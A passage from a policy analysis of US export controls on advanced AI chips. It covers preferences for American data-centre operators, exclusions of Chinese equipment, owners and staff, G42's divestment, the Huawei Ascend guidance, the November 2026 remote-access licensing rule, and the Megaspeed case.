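The arguments for American operators fit Microsoft or Google much better than American companies in general. A 30-person cloud startup in Texas also has a US headquarters and answers to US courts, but it may have little experience screening customers, no security team, and only one foreign site to lose. The exemption in the five countries appears to treat such a startup the same as Microsoft or Google. The AI Diffusion Rule was stricter on this point, because it would have required even American UVEUs to meet the security conditions in Supplement No. 10.

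As a result, a local operator may have to meet stricter conditions than its American competitor. A Malaysian company that applies for a license can expect BIS to ask about its guards, administrators and customers, and BIS can make its answers conditions of the license. An exempt American company operating in Malaysia has to meet reporting requirements. It is also prohibited from supplying the chips to barred users and is subject to the new control on remote access, but neither rule sets standards for its physical security or its administrators.

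American cloud companies answer to US courts, but this helps only if US law forbids the conduct in question. From 2009, BIS took the position that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Export controls therefore did not generally stop American cloud companies from renting chips to Chinese customers that could not buy them.

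BIS's test accepts either a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent. Read literally, it would also exempt a company with its head office in Virginia and an owner in the Gulf. A Chinese owner would trigger the older license requirement, but owners from most other countries would not. Such definitions could matter to G42 and Core42, which must "become U.S. companies" by April 2027 to stay on the UAE list.

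Microsoft has almost 1,000 full-time employees and related staff in the UAE, from 40 countries. Nationality is weak evidence of whether an employee is honest, and Microsoft can vet its staff and restrict their access. But employees who live in the UAE have to obey its police and courts, and some have families there. If the authorities ordered a technician to open a server room and Microsoft told the technician to refuse, the technician would be in a very difficult position.

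Supporters of the preference for American operators can answer that local law binds a local operator even more tightly. An American company can at least keep the most powerful administrator accounts in the United States, detect an intrusion from there, and disable logins before anyone uses the machines. This argument is good if the company has set up its systems that way. BIS could check by asking exempt companies to report which company guards each site, which one administers the servers and from where, and which one signs contracts with customers. This would take the companies little work because they already have the information.

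The preference for American operators also protects the companies that lead the market. A Malaysian company that wants 500 chips now has to wait for a license, while an American competitor can install them and start signing up customers. Unlike UVEU status, the exemption helps small American providers as well as large ones. A local company cannot qualify for it by improving its security, because eligibility depends on nationality.

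The best reply is that a well-run Malaysian operator can still apply for a license, which BIS can approve after case-by-case review. The strength of this reply will depend on how long BIS takes and how often it approves applications, and the rule has been in force for less than three weeks. Serene Nah, who heads the Asia-Pacific business of the American data center company Digital Realty, cautioned that the rule is still interim. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

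### What host governments want

Singapore's government responded to the rule by calling the country "a trusted international business hub" with a strong rule of law. It is also seeking trusted access to advanced chips for Singaporean companies and other legitimate businesses there, EconoTimes reports. It thus accepts the idea of a trusted operator but rejects limiting that status to American companies.

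Host governments have several reasons to want domestic operators. A domestic company pays more of its profits and taxes at home and trains local engineers, and the government can give it orders in an emergency. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US courts can also order an American provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. A foreign health ministry may therefore avoid American operators, although the US government values them because they answer to US courts.

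The UAE shows how a host government can get around the preference for US operators. It let Microsoft build first, while G42, which Microsoft calls the country's sovereign AI company, accepted US standards under an agreement with Microsoft. Smith told Semafor that greater familiarity in Washington with G42's security measures would help it win licenses, and G42 received them later that month. The partnership may have helped, though the UAE's diplomacy and its investment pledge, which few other governments could afford to match, probably counted for at least as much.

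Southeast Asian governments can offer their own enforcement as an alternative to American operators. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for high-performance American AI chips that leave or pass through the country, and its officials are checking whether one importer's chips later left lawfully. Thailand's vice minister for commerce promised closer scrutiny of data centers and said the country does not want to become a transshipment hub for goods going to China. Such measures could be more useful to the United States than having an American company run the data center, because local customs officers and police can inspect a warehouse at short notice, which US officials usually cannot do.

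In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, further license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. But the rule's summary includes no standard that a country could meet to become exempt from the license requirement. If one of these governments tightened its customs checks despite the political difficulty, it would want to know what its companies would get in return.

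Such pressure could also push buyers toward Chinese suppliers, as Smith warned the Trump administration in 2025. Greg Poling of the Center for Strategic and International Studies expects it to become "progressively harder" for companies in the region to work with both American and Chinese technology, until they have to choose. For now, the rule does not force that choice on everyone, because it applies to particular shipments and uses. An operator in Johor that wants American chips can keep some Chinese business, but US officials are likely to examine its equipment suppliers, shareholders and employees much more closely when it applies for a license.

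## Keeping out Chinese equipment, owners and staff

US officials cannot tell from the location of a company's headquarters who built its network, who lent it money or where its technicians used to work. In Supplement No. 10, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set conditions on all three for any company seeking validated end user (VEU) status, including American companies. BIS never enforced these conditions, but similar demands have shaped actual approvals. Microsoft's 2024 license for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) barred certain people from its data center, and G42 scrapped its Chinese hardware before it got its own license.

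The drafted conditions applied to Macau and all arms-embargoed countries, of which King & Spalding's *New Data Center Validated End User Program* (2024) lists 23. China makes nearly all the data center equipment that comes from these countries, so the equipment rules would mainly have affected Chinese equipment. The staff rules would also have affected people from Lebanon, Iraq, Sudan and Syria, many of whom work in the Gulf.

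### Chips, network gear and cameras

An applicant had to show that it had "eliminated supply chain dependencies" on advanced chips, servers and networking equipment from companies with headquarters in those countries. Networking equipment included high-speed links between computers, telecommunications gear and encryption devices. The duty also covered equipment and services that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, lists as national security risks. The FCC's list includes network gear from Huawei and ZTE and some uses of Hikvision and Dahua cameras, so an applicant's security cameras could have held up its application.

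Chinese network gear poses a clear security risk. A manufacturer that updates the software in a switch may be able to copy or block the traffic passing through it, and its repair staff need access to the site. Chinese AI chips pose a less obvious risk to American chips nearby, and excluding them would mainly have deprived Huawei of customers.

BIS classified equipment by where the manufacturer was headquartered, not where the equipment was made. A Chinese company's server would have counted as Chinese even with Nvidia chips inside, while a switch that an American company made in Shenzhen would not. King & Spalding describes the supply chain plan in the earlier October 2024 program as a way to keep out "China-origin equipment". Few data centers could do that literally, because so many cables, fans and power supplies come from Chinese factories. The later version was more workable, but it had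 no specific provisions for batteries, transformers or cooling systems, some of which suppliers can access over a network.

BIS did not define a "dependency", so it is unclear whether one old Huawei router would have counted. It also placed the duty on the whole company instead of the approved site. A telecommunications company with Huawei equipment throughout its mobile network might therefore have had to replace much of that network to get chips for a single data center.

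### Shareholders, lenders and investments

For ownership, BIS borrowed a test called *foreign ownership, control or influence* from the rules for private companies that handle classified US information. The test covers more than majority ownership. A shareholder with a 10 percent stake and a veto over appointments can influence a company, and so can a bank that can demand early repayment of a loan. The applicant, its parents and its subsidiaries had to show that no such influence led back to an arms-embargoed country or Macau.

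Reviewers would also have considered the company's finances, any record of unauthorized technology transfer, and security agreements between the governments involved. They would have examined senior managers' and owners' connections with the governments, companies and nationals of those countries. BIS did not specify what size of ownership stake would disqualify a company. Under the rules for classified work, a company with foreign owners can sometimes keep its clearance by handing sensitive decisions to approved American directors, but Supplement No. 10 did not provide for such arrangements.

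To inform reviewers, BIS required companies to report all ownership stakes held by, and debts owed to, companies from arms-embargoed countries and parties on the Entity List or the Treasury Department's main sanctions list. It exempted investments below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower. The limit was therefore $1 million for any company worth more than $100 million. In a company worth $1 trillion, that is 0.0001 percent of the shares.

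The exception covered only companies whose shares traded mainly in the United States or one of the 18 allied countries. A private company, or one listed in Abu Dhabi, would have had to report every such stake, however small. Investors could not have avoided being reported by splitting a purchase, because BIS added together the holdings of affiliated investors and of all agencies of the same government. But companies such as Microsoft or Oracle could hardly have produced a complete report, because a large listed company often does not know who its small shareholders are. Most people hold shares through brokers and funds, and US securities law generally requires investors to disclose only stakes above 5 percent.

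Companies also had to tell the US government about joint ventures and other cooperation of any size with the same parties. They could have no ties, including joint research, to "military end users" or "military-intelligence end users". This requirement named no countries, which could have caused trouble for a Gulf company working with its own country's armed forces. BIS probably had China and a few other adversaries in mind, because it uses those terms mainly in its controls on those countries.

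Since January 2025, Treasury Department rules have barred Americans from some investments in Chinese chip, quantum computing and AI companies and required them to report others. Another condition would have made every VEU follow these rules as if it were American, with one fewer exception than American investors have. Foreign companies would have filed their reports with BIS instead of the Treasury. The duty extended to parent companies, so on a literal reading, a sovereign wealth fund that owned a data center operator would have had to apply the rules to its whole portfolio.

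### Who could enter the data center

The staff conditions depended on a person's past employers. For anyone who would enter the data center without an escort, BIS drafted these checks:

| Employment history | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A government, military or intelligence service in an arms-embargoed country or Macau | Excluded |
| An organization on the Entity List or a US sanctions list | Excluded |
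| Any other company with headquarters in an arms-embargoed country or Macau | Extra vetting for continuing ties, relationships and obligations |
| None of these | Check of the person's own name against US sanctions lists |

The rule excluded people because of their past employers, not their nationality. A Chinese citizen who had worked only for Singaporean companies would have needed just the sanctions check, while a Malaysian who had once worked for Huawei, which is on the Entity List, would have been excluded. That is easier to defend than a ban by nationality, but it could still be very unfair, because BIS set no time limit and made no distinction between jobs. A Lebanese electrician who once maintained a public hospital in Beirut would have counted as having worked for a government in an arms-embargoed country. A Syrian who did compulsory military service might have counted too. BIS wrote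 that such people "should be excluded", which perhaps left operators some room for exceptions.

Nationality did matter in the ownership test, because the reviewers' counterintelligence concerns included managers' connections with Chinese nationals, so a chief executive with relatives in Shanghai might reasonably have worried about the test.

The staff conditions left security gaps. A recruit can leave a job off a résumé, and a technician whose family in China is under pressure may never have worked for a Chinese company. The extra vetting addressed such pressure directly, but BIS required it only for people who had worked for a Chinese employer. The exclusions applied to unescorted entry. For people who could log in remotely, BIS required the operator to write a vetting plan but did not say whom the plan should exclude. The supplement separately required a program against insider threats,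 which matters most for model weights.

Microsoft's UAE license used a different test. Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024) reported that Microsoft had to keep out personnel "from" arms-embargoed countries or on the Entity List. A Reuters account in The Edge Malaysia adds that the restrictions covered people physically in China, the Chinese government, and anyone working for an organization headquartered in China. On this description, the license restricted people by where they were and whom they worked for at the time, rather than by nationality. A former Huawei engineer on Microsoft's payroll could have entered under the license but not under Supplement No. 10.

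### BIS's warning about Huawei's Ascend chips

BIS continued to discourage the use of Chinese AI chips when it gave up the AI Diffusion Rule. Its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), issued the same day, warns that anyone who uses Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D risks breaking US law. The warning also covers any other chip at the 3A090 level from a company headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. It applies to users everywhere, including those who don't want American chips.

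The foreign direct product rules probably bring these chips under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) even if they never leave China. If so, the designer needed a license to send its design files to the factory, and the factory needed one to send back the finished chips. A license could also be required if certain Entity List companies were involved. Without those licenses, someone probably violated the EAR in making each chip.

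General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to buy, use, store, finance or service an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. Under the EAR, being aware of a high probability that a violation has occurred counts as knowing. BIS made it much harder for a buyer to plead ignorance by announcing that violations are highly probable.

*Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) traces this technique to 2022. Until then, BIS had applied General Prohibition Ten mainly when a company reported its own illegal exports and needed permission to deal with the goods again. After Russia invaded Ukraine, BIS published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown into Russia illegally, which put mechanics and fuel suppliers on notice. Lichtenbaum, a lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, thinks the chip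 guidance works the same way.

A buyer can protect itself by confirming with its supplier that BIS licensed both the transfer of the design and the delivery of the chip. Huawei is very unlikely to have such licenses, so the licensing requirement comes close to a ban on Ascend chips. BIS exempts only people who obtain a chip solely to test what it can do. Penalties can include fines, prison and the loss of access to American goods.

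BIS has a strong legal case against a company that fills a data center with Ascend chips, as long as it can show that a violation took place. But according to Lichtenbaum, its officials have also told industry that supplying any part for a server that will contain such a chip could bring enforcement, and that a software update supporting the chip counts as servicing it. He finds the legal basis for this unclear, because a company that sells a cooling fan to a server maker is not using or servicing the chip. He suggests that BIS publish its interpretation and its reasoning. That seems right, because a company that has to guess may drop harmless business or ignore the warning altogether.

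### What G42 gave up

Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024) reports that G42 held talks with BIS in 2023 and privately agreed to reduce its presence in China or face possible punishment. A senior G42 representative later said the company had "willingly" sold its stakes in ByteDance, the phone maker Honor and the server maker xFusion that November. Fortune (2023) reported that in December G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, announced that the company would phase out purchases of hardware from Huawei, which had supplied servers and other data center equipment. By February 2024, G42's $10 billion investment arm said it had sold all its investments in China. Microsoft announced its investment in G42 two months later.

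CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* gives the best account of what happened to the hardware. CSIS researchers visited the UAE in late 2024, and G42 told them it had scrapped Chinese equipment worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though one representative admitted that much of it had already lost a good deal of its value. Microsoft officials said their staff had visited G42's facilities and seen Huawei equipment being removed and discarded.

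That is useful evidence, but it comes from a company with a large investment in G42. Seeing equipment leave some buildings also doesn't show that none remains in others. No US agency has published an inventory, and the terms of the 2023 understanding are secret, so outsiders cannot compare what G42 promised with what it did.

The sale of the investments looks weaker. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that the stakes had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment company. The UAE's national security adviser, who chairs G42, also oversees Lunate. CSIS calls the sale more a reorganization than a true divestment. It also found Beijing's lack of public objection peculiar, because China has retaliated against other countries for removing Chinese equipment, and wondered whether the two governments had a quiet agreement. That is speculation, and China may have decided that its trade with the UAE mattered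 more.

Members of Congress had doubts about G42 from the start. In January 2024, Representative Mike Gallagher asked the Commerce Department to consider adding G42 to the Entity List (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military*, 2024). In the letter, which The Cipher Brief reproduces, he warned that Huawei could get advanced hardware and cloud computing through partners like G42. That July, after Microsoft invested in G42, Gallagher's successor John Moolenaar and Representative Michael McCaul requested a classified briefing. The committee acknowledged Microsoft's pledge to wind down G42's Chinese investments but said "the devil is in the details".

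A more serious allegation came on October 25, 2025, when the *Financial Times* reported that US intelligence collected in 2022 suggested G42 had given Huawei technology that improved the range of Chinese air-to-air missiles. *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), from the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, notes that the report is unconfirmed but urges an intelligence review and a possible suspension of technology transfers. The allegation bears on how far to trust G42's word, but the alleged transfer came before the company separated from its Chinese partners, so it does not prove that the separation failed. The Commerce Department approved chip exports to G42 less than four weeks after the story appeared.

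### Ownership that a company can rearrange

Supplement No. 10 would probably not have covered G42's transfer to Lunate. Its conditions extended to a company's parents and subsidiaries, and Lunate was apparently neither to G42, even though the same official oversaw both companies. The Treasury's investment rules would not have required a sale, because they restrict only new investments. BIS privately pressed G42 into doing more than the agency's general rule would have required, but the public cannot check the result.

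Partners create a similar problem. When the CSIS researchers visited, G42 owned 60 percent of Khazna, the builder of Microsoft's Emirati data centers, and e&, a state-owned telecommunications company, owned the other 40 percent. That February, e& had agreed to keep working with Huawei on its networks and data centers. Khazna's eligibility could have depended on whether a 40 percent shareholder counts as a "parent," a word BIS did not define in the supplement.

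Chinese owners can also operate through American companies. In September 2026, *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) described concern over the American subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. A test of influence, based on who can give a company orders, handles such cases better than a test based on its office address. But it takes far more work, and investigators need access to shareholder agreements and loan contracts that may be in several countries.

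BIS has since moved toward the simpler test for G42 by expecting it to become a US company by April 2027. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports that critics fear G42 could rent its computing power to Beijing. A US headquarters alone would not prevent that.

### The cost of replacing equipment

Few companies could follow G42's example. By its own figures, it scrapped hardware worth nearly twice as much as the roughly $1 billion of chips its first license allowed. A G42 executive told CSIS that compliance was making its costs too high and driving customers to competitors with looser controls. The executive wanted the United States to standardize the requirements and apply them worldwide.

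BIS asked applicants to prove that they had already ended their dependence on Chinese equipment, which made the cost harder to bear. A Malaysian operator would have had to remove a working network before it knew whether it would get any chips. It would have been fairer to approve the application and set a deadline for replacing the equipment, as BIS was willing to do for staff vetting and the security standards.

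### Whether exclusion sends buyers to Huawei

Critics of the exclusions argue that a country forced to choose between the United States and China may choose China. A senior Microsoft representative told CSIS that Huawei was exploiting slow American approvals "to the extreme". An Emirati official said that Chinese technology was inferior but that the UAE had to get advanced technology from somewhere.

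The UAE still chose American chips, mainly because its officials thought they were better and because China could not make enough of its own. American officials also saw the exclusions as a way to win the market. Fortune (2024) quotes a White House official, Tarun Chhabra, calling the effort to work with Microsoft as an alternative to Huawei "generally a positive development". The approach depends on the American lead, because a buyer would give up much more by excluding Chinese suppliers if Huawei could deliver comparable chips in large numbers.

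*Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reports that Malaysia was considering Huawei chips for a $494 million national AI project, more than a year after the Ascend guidance. At the time, Malaysian buyers did not generally need a license for American chips, and BIS had long since abandoned Supplement No. 10, so exclusion cannot fully explain Malaysia's interest in Huawei. The license requirement that BIS introduced two months later may have strengthened that interest.

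A country's willingness to give up Chinese suppliers depends largely on what it gets in return. One Emirati official told CSIS that the government hesitated to go further until Washington explained what it would take to move up in the export control system. Another resented the UAE's place in Group D:4 alongside "our crazy neighbors". In July 2026, BIS moved the UAE from D:4 to A:5, where it joined close US partners, according to the Federal Register. But BIS based the move mainly on the UAE's value as an ally, so the Malaysian and Indonesian governments still can't tell how much they would gain by removing Huawei's equipment.

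## Screening the customers who rent the chips

A data center with no Chinese equipment, shareholders or staff can still rent its chips to a Chinese company. Until November 2026 that was usually legal, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not treat renting out a computer as exporting it. Large rentals to Chinese companies now require a license, so operators have to find out who their customers are.

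### Why renting was not exporting

In October 2008, BIS received a question about how the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit goods, software or technology to the user. A provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality, and it did not become an exporter when the customer sent the results abroad.

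Under the opinion, a provider still could not knowingly help with missiles or with chemical or biological weapons. If a computer had gone abroad under a license that restricted who could use it, the restriction continued to apply when the machine became part of a cloud service. BIS made an exception for clouds that spread work across many machines so that nobody could tell which customer was using which, because it thought applying the restriction there was impractical. An AI operator today could hardly rely on that exception, since it normally assigns particular servers to a large customer for weeks or months.

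BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to software. A foreign user who runs a program on an American server sends in data and gets processed data back, but the program stays on the server. Even a foreign government could use restricted encryption software this way without a license.

These answers made sense when customers rented computers to store files or run routine programs. But for training AI models, renting is nearly as good as owning, because the customer brings its data and leaves with the model. According to Fortune (2025), the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centers there and take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report. If the report was accurate, the rental itself probably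 needed no US license.

### Two earlier attempts to close the gap

On May 13, 2025, the day it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS warned that a license may be required when someone knows that chips will be used to train AI models for companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. The warning covered exporters that supply chips to foreign cloud companies, cloud companies that use chips they already have for such training, and Americans who support it. But it relied on older controls on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, so operators had to guess whether a customer's model would end up with the Chinese military. Training a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer, for example, did not clearly require a license.

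The Remote Access Security Act is a more direct solution. It would let BIS control access to a chip over a network much as it controls exports. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill appears not to have become law, and if the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The bill would still be useful, because BIS's November 2026 rule regulates chips rather than access. It requires a license to send chips to a data center, or to put them to a new use there, if the data center will serve certain customers. When an American company buys chips in the United States and runs them in Virginia, nobody exports them, so the rule appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents them. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes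 that the rule "materially narrows" the old position without entirely overturning it.

### When the new rule requires a license

The new control, section 744.24 of the EAR, covers advanced chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. An exporter needs a license if it knows that a data center will use these items to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. China is by far the largest of these markets, so "Chinese customer" here means any company that meets this test.

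As with BIS's warning about Huawei's chips, being aware of a high probability counts as knowing. If a server maker ships to a cloud company in Osaka that has told investors its main customer is in Beijing, the server maker has knowledge even if the purchase order never mentions China. Avoiding the question doesn't protect the server maker, because the EAR treats deliberate ignorance as evidence of knowledge.

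The wording used by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covers both "direct or indirect" access and computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese customer. It would therefore cover a Singaporean contractor that rents chips to train a model for a company in Shenzhen. It might even cover a Chinese company that makes very heavy use of someone else's model running in the data center, though BIS probably did not intend this.

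Companies can't escape the rule by building American chips into foreign products. The EAR normally doesn't cover foreign products with only a small share of controlled American content, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption doesn't apply when someone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use.

BIS reviews applications case by case, so operators may still get permission to serve large Chinese customers. That standard is milder than the presumption of denial ByteDance would face if it tried to buy H200s for a Malaysian data center. In Malaysia and the four other countries BIS added in November, a local operator would also need a license to receive the chips.

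### Counting to 12 million TPP

The threshold is fixed in TPP, so newer chips reach it in smaller numbers:

| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | about 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | about 760 |
| B200 | about 35,900 | about 330 |
| GB300 | about 59,900 | about 200 |

Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72. An operator could rent two full racks to a Chinese customer without a license, but a third would exceed the threshold.

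Operators must also add up computing power across "linked data centers", which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Otherwise an operator could split one large cluster among several buildings and call each a separate data center. The firm suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Separation would make compliance easier to demonstrate, but an operator could also use it to evade the rule by running ten disconnected sites with 700 H100s each.

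It is less clear how to count several customers. Suppose the Osaka company rents 500 H100s (7.9 million TPP) to a Chinese game developer and 300 (4.7 million TPP) to an unrelated Chinese startup. Only their combined total exceeds the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another for "companies". An operator would be safest counting all its Chinese customers together.

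The threshold also does not account for how long a customer rents the chips, because TPP measures processing speed rather than total computing. On its face, a Chinese customer that rents 2,000 H100s for a week exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 for a year does not, although the second gets about 18 times as much computing.

### New customers for chips already abroad

Most chips outlast their first rental contracts. An operator might buy them to serve a European bank and rent them to a Chinese company two years later, when the exporter is no longer involved. BIS covers this by treating the new use as an in-country transfer when the operator starts serving a large Chinese customer, even if the chips stay in the same rack.

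The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must then get the license, even if they took no part in the original purchase. This is probably the rule's most important addition for operators, because it makes them responsible for every later change in their customers.

BIS treats existing services differently. A data center that was providing more than the threshold to Chinese customers before the rule was published must get a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, 2026. If it continues without one, it will "face future export restrictions".

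The February deadline is tight because a license application can take 90 days or longer. An operator that applied correctly on the first day could still be waiting for an answer when the deadline arrives. BIS accepts comments on the rule until January 19, which leaves it 29 days to correct the provision before operators must comply.

### The argument over past services

Morrison Foerster writes that, besides setting a deadline for existing services, the BIS rule makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access. BIS might therefore hold past conduct against an operator that applies for a license, even if the operator has already dropped its Chinese customers.

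Operators have a good defense in the 2009 and 2014 opinions, in which BIS said that renting out computing power was not subject to the EAR and that providers need not ask about nationality. BIS can reply that it wrote each opinion for one inquirer on particular facts, that it warned in 2009 that other facts might lead to different obligations, and that its May 2025 statement put the industry on notice about AI training. That reply is weak for ordinary commercial rentals, because if BIS believed they already needed a license, it is hard to see why it had to write a new rule.

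The threat of "future export restrictions" also suggests that BIS is being somewhat cautious. When a data center continues an existing contract, nobody ships a chip or starts a new use, so it may be hard to identify a transaction that lacked a license. BIS can deny the operator more chips without settling that question in court.

A related dispute concerns advanced chips that Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere bought outright before BIS confirmed in May 2026 that such purchases need a license. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" circulated in Washington in late May, two days before BIS issued its guidance. BIS maintains that the requirement has applied since November 2023, but administration officials argued among themselves over whether their policy had left a gap.

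The May 2026 guidance did not require data centers to stop using those chips, as NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* points out. The November rule may indirectly require this. If a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary runs more than 12 million TPP for its parent in Hangzhou, it seems to be a data center serving a Chinese customer and would need a license by February.

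### The exception for recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social media app plays next. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models. The exception also avoids disrupting ordinary commerce, because shopping and video apps with Chinese parent companies serve users worldwide from data centers near those users.

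Screening customers is difficult because recommender systems can run on the same chips as chatbots. A person who wrote to BIS in 2008 explained that a cloud provider "has no visibility to the actual application run by the customer". A company could rent 5,000 H100s for recommendations, use 3,000 for that purpose and train a language model on the rest at night. Some companies also now build recommenders from the same kind of neural network as language models, so even an honest customer might be unsure how to describe a project.

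BIS could have required the customer to run recommenders on separate servers, or capped the exception at a quantity the customer's traffic could justify. Neither the rule's summary nor its introduction mentions such a limit. ByteDance and Alibaba probably benefit most from the exception, because they run very large recommender systems and also develop some of China's leading AI models.

### What is known about Megaspeed

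The case of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company accused of passing billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms, shows how hard it can be to learn who a customer is. Public discussion tends to mix up three accusations against it. If chips physically went to China without a license, someone broke the law. If a Chinese parent secretly controlled Megaspeed, the company needed licenses for its purchases wherever it used the chips. But if Megaspeed was truly Singaporean and only rented customers in China the use of chips in Malaysia or Indonesia, the rentals were probably legal at the time.

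Official statements and company filings establish some of the facts about Megaspeed. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) reports that the company began in 2015 as 7Road International and was renamed Megaspeed in March 2023. It is wholly owned by Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed in October 2023. Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue grew from zero to $294 million.

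The US investigation of Megaspeed began in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments (The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026). In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month US agents and Singaporean officers inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

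Singapore's police found too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed offenses over suspected false declarations about server purchases. But they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role, and Singapore has barred her from returning. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

Where the chips went and who used them remain disputed. Cherney, reporting for Reuters, relays a New York Times account that Megaspeed sent chips to Malaysia and Indonesia, where they appeared to serve customers in China remotely. In a letter asking the Commerce Department to investigate, Senator Tom Cotton (2025) called Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, which he described as a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. The old company name is evidence of a past connection, but it does not prove who controls Megaspeed now.

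The most specific figures are second-hand. Crypto News Navigator, citing customs records, reports that Megaspeed imported 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. More than half were from the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and GB300, but Nvidia staff who visited the data centers reportedly saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips. The rest may have been in storage or at sites the staff did not visit, so the discrepancy warrants investigation but does not prove smuggling. The publication also describes Megaspeed leasing capacity to Alibaba at many Southeast Asian sites.

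Megaspeed said in December 2025 that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of violations, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), and Nvidia has called the diversion claims "debunked". A criminal investigation that continues a year later casts some doubt on both statements. In November 2026, Megaspeed hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). A census could help settle whether chips are missing, but it would not show who had used the ones that are present.

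Some US authorities also suspect that Alice Huang had ties to Chinese intelligence. Beijing rejects this, and Reuters could not verify it.

### How an operator screens a customer

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centers and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence", which must cover any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. Its summary of the rule does not set out a procedure. Operators will probably adapt the *know your customer* checks that banks use. The H200 rule (Federal Register, 2026) uses the same term for the screening expected of recipients in China.

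An operator first has to verify that the customer exists and is who it says it is. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies collect each foreign customer's name, address, email, telephone number, internet addresses and source of payment, and identify its owners. A careful operator would also check the company and its managers against the Entity List. These checks stop crude fraud, but a real company with genuine papers passes them easily. Megaspeed's filings list two Singaporean citizens as its only officers. According to media reports, Alice Huang stopped being managing director in late 2023, yet US agencies say she was chief executive in June 2025. An operator that relied on titles and filings could have missed Huang, the person it most needed to ask about.

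A company's age can also mislead. In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to look closely at customers incorporated after October 2022, when the chip controls began. Megaspeed dates from 2015, so it would have passed this check, although it had no revenue until 2024.

The operator next identifies the customer's ultimate parent. It asks for an ownership chart, traces each shareholder up to people or a listed company, and checks the chart against public registers. For Megaspeed, the first step leads to Swiftdata, another Singapore company with the same two officers. A check that stopped there would find a Singaporean parent. To go further, the operator has to ask for shareholder agreements, loan contracts and the names of the people behind any nominees, which a customer in a hurry may refuse to provide. Many Chinese companies have moved their headquarters to Singapore to reduce the risks from US-China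 tension. If a founder moves the head office and holding company there but keeps the engineers in Beijing, the operator has to decide whether the move was real.

Payment records can reveal backers who do not appear on an ownership chart. The operator can check whether the money comes from the customer's own account, whether a third party guarantees the contract, and whether the customer could plausibly afford it. Megaspeed's accounts should have raised questions. AsiaOne reports that the company held $3 billion in assets in 2024 but used only $844,555 in cash for investing activities that year. Someone presumably supplied the hardware on credit or leased it, or customers paid in advance. These arrangements are common in the data center business, but whoever finances almost an entire company may well have a say in who uses its chips. A supplier could have asked who was financing Megaspeed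 before delivering the chips.

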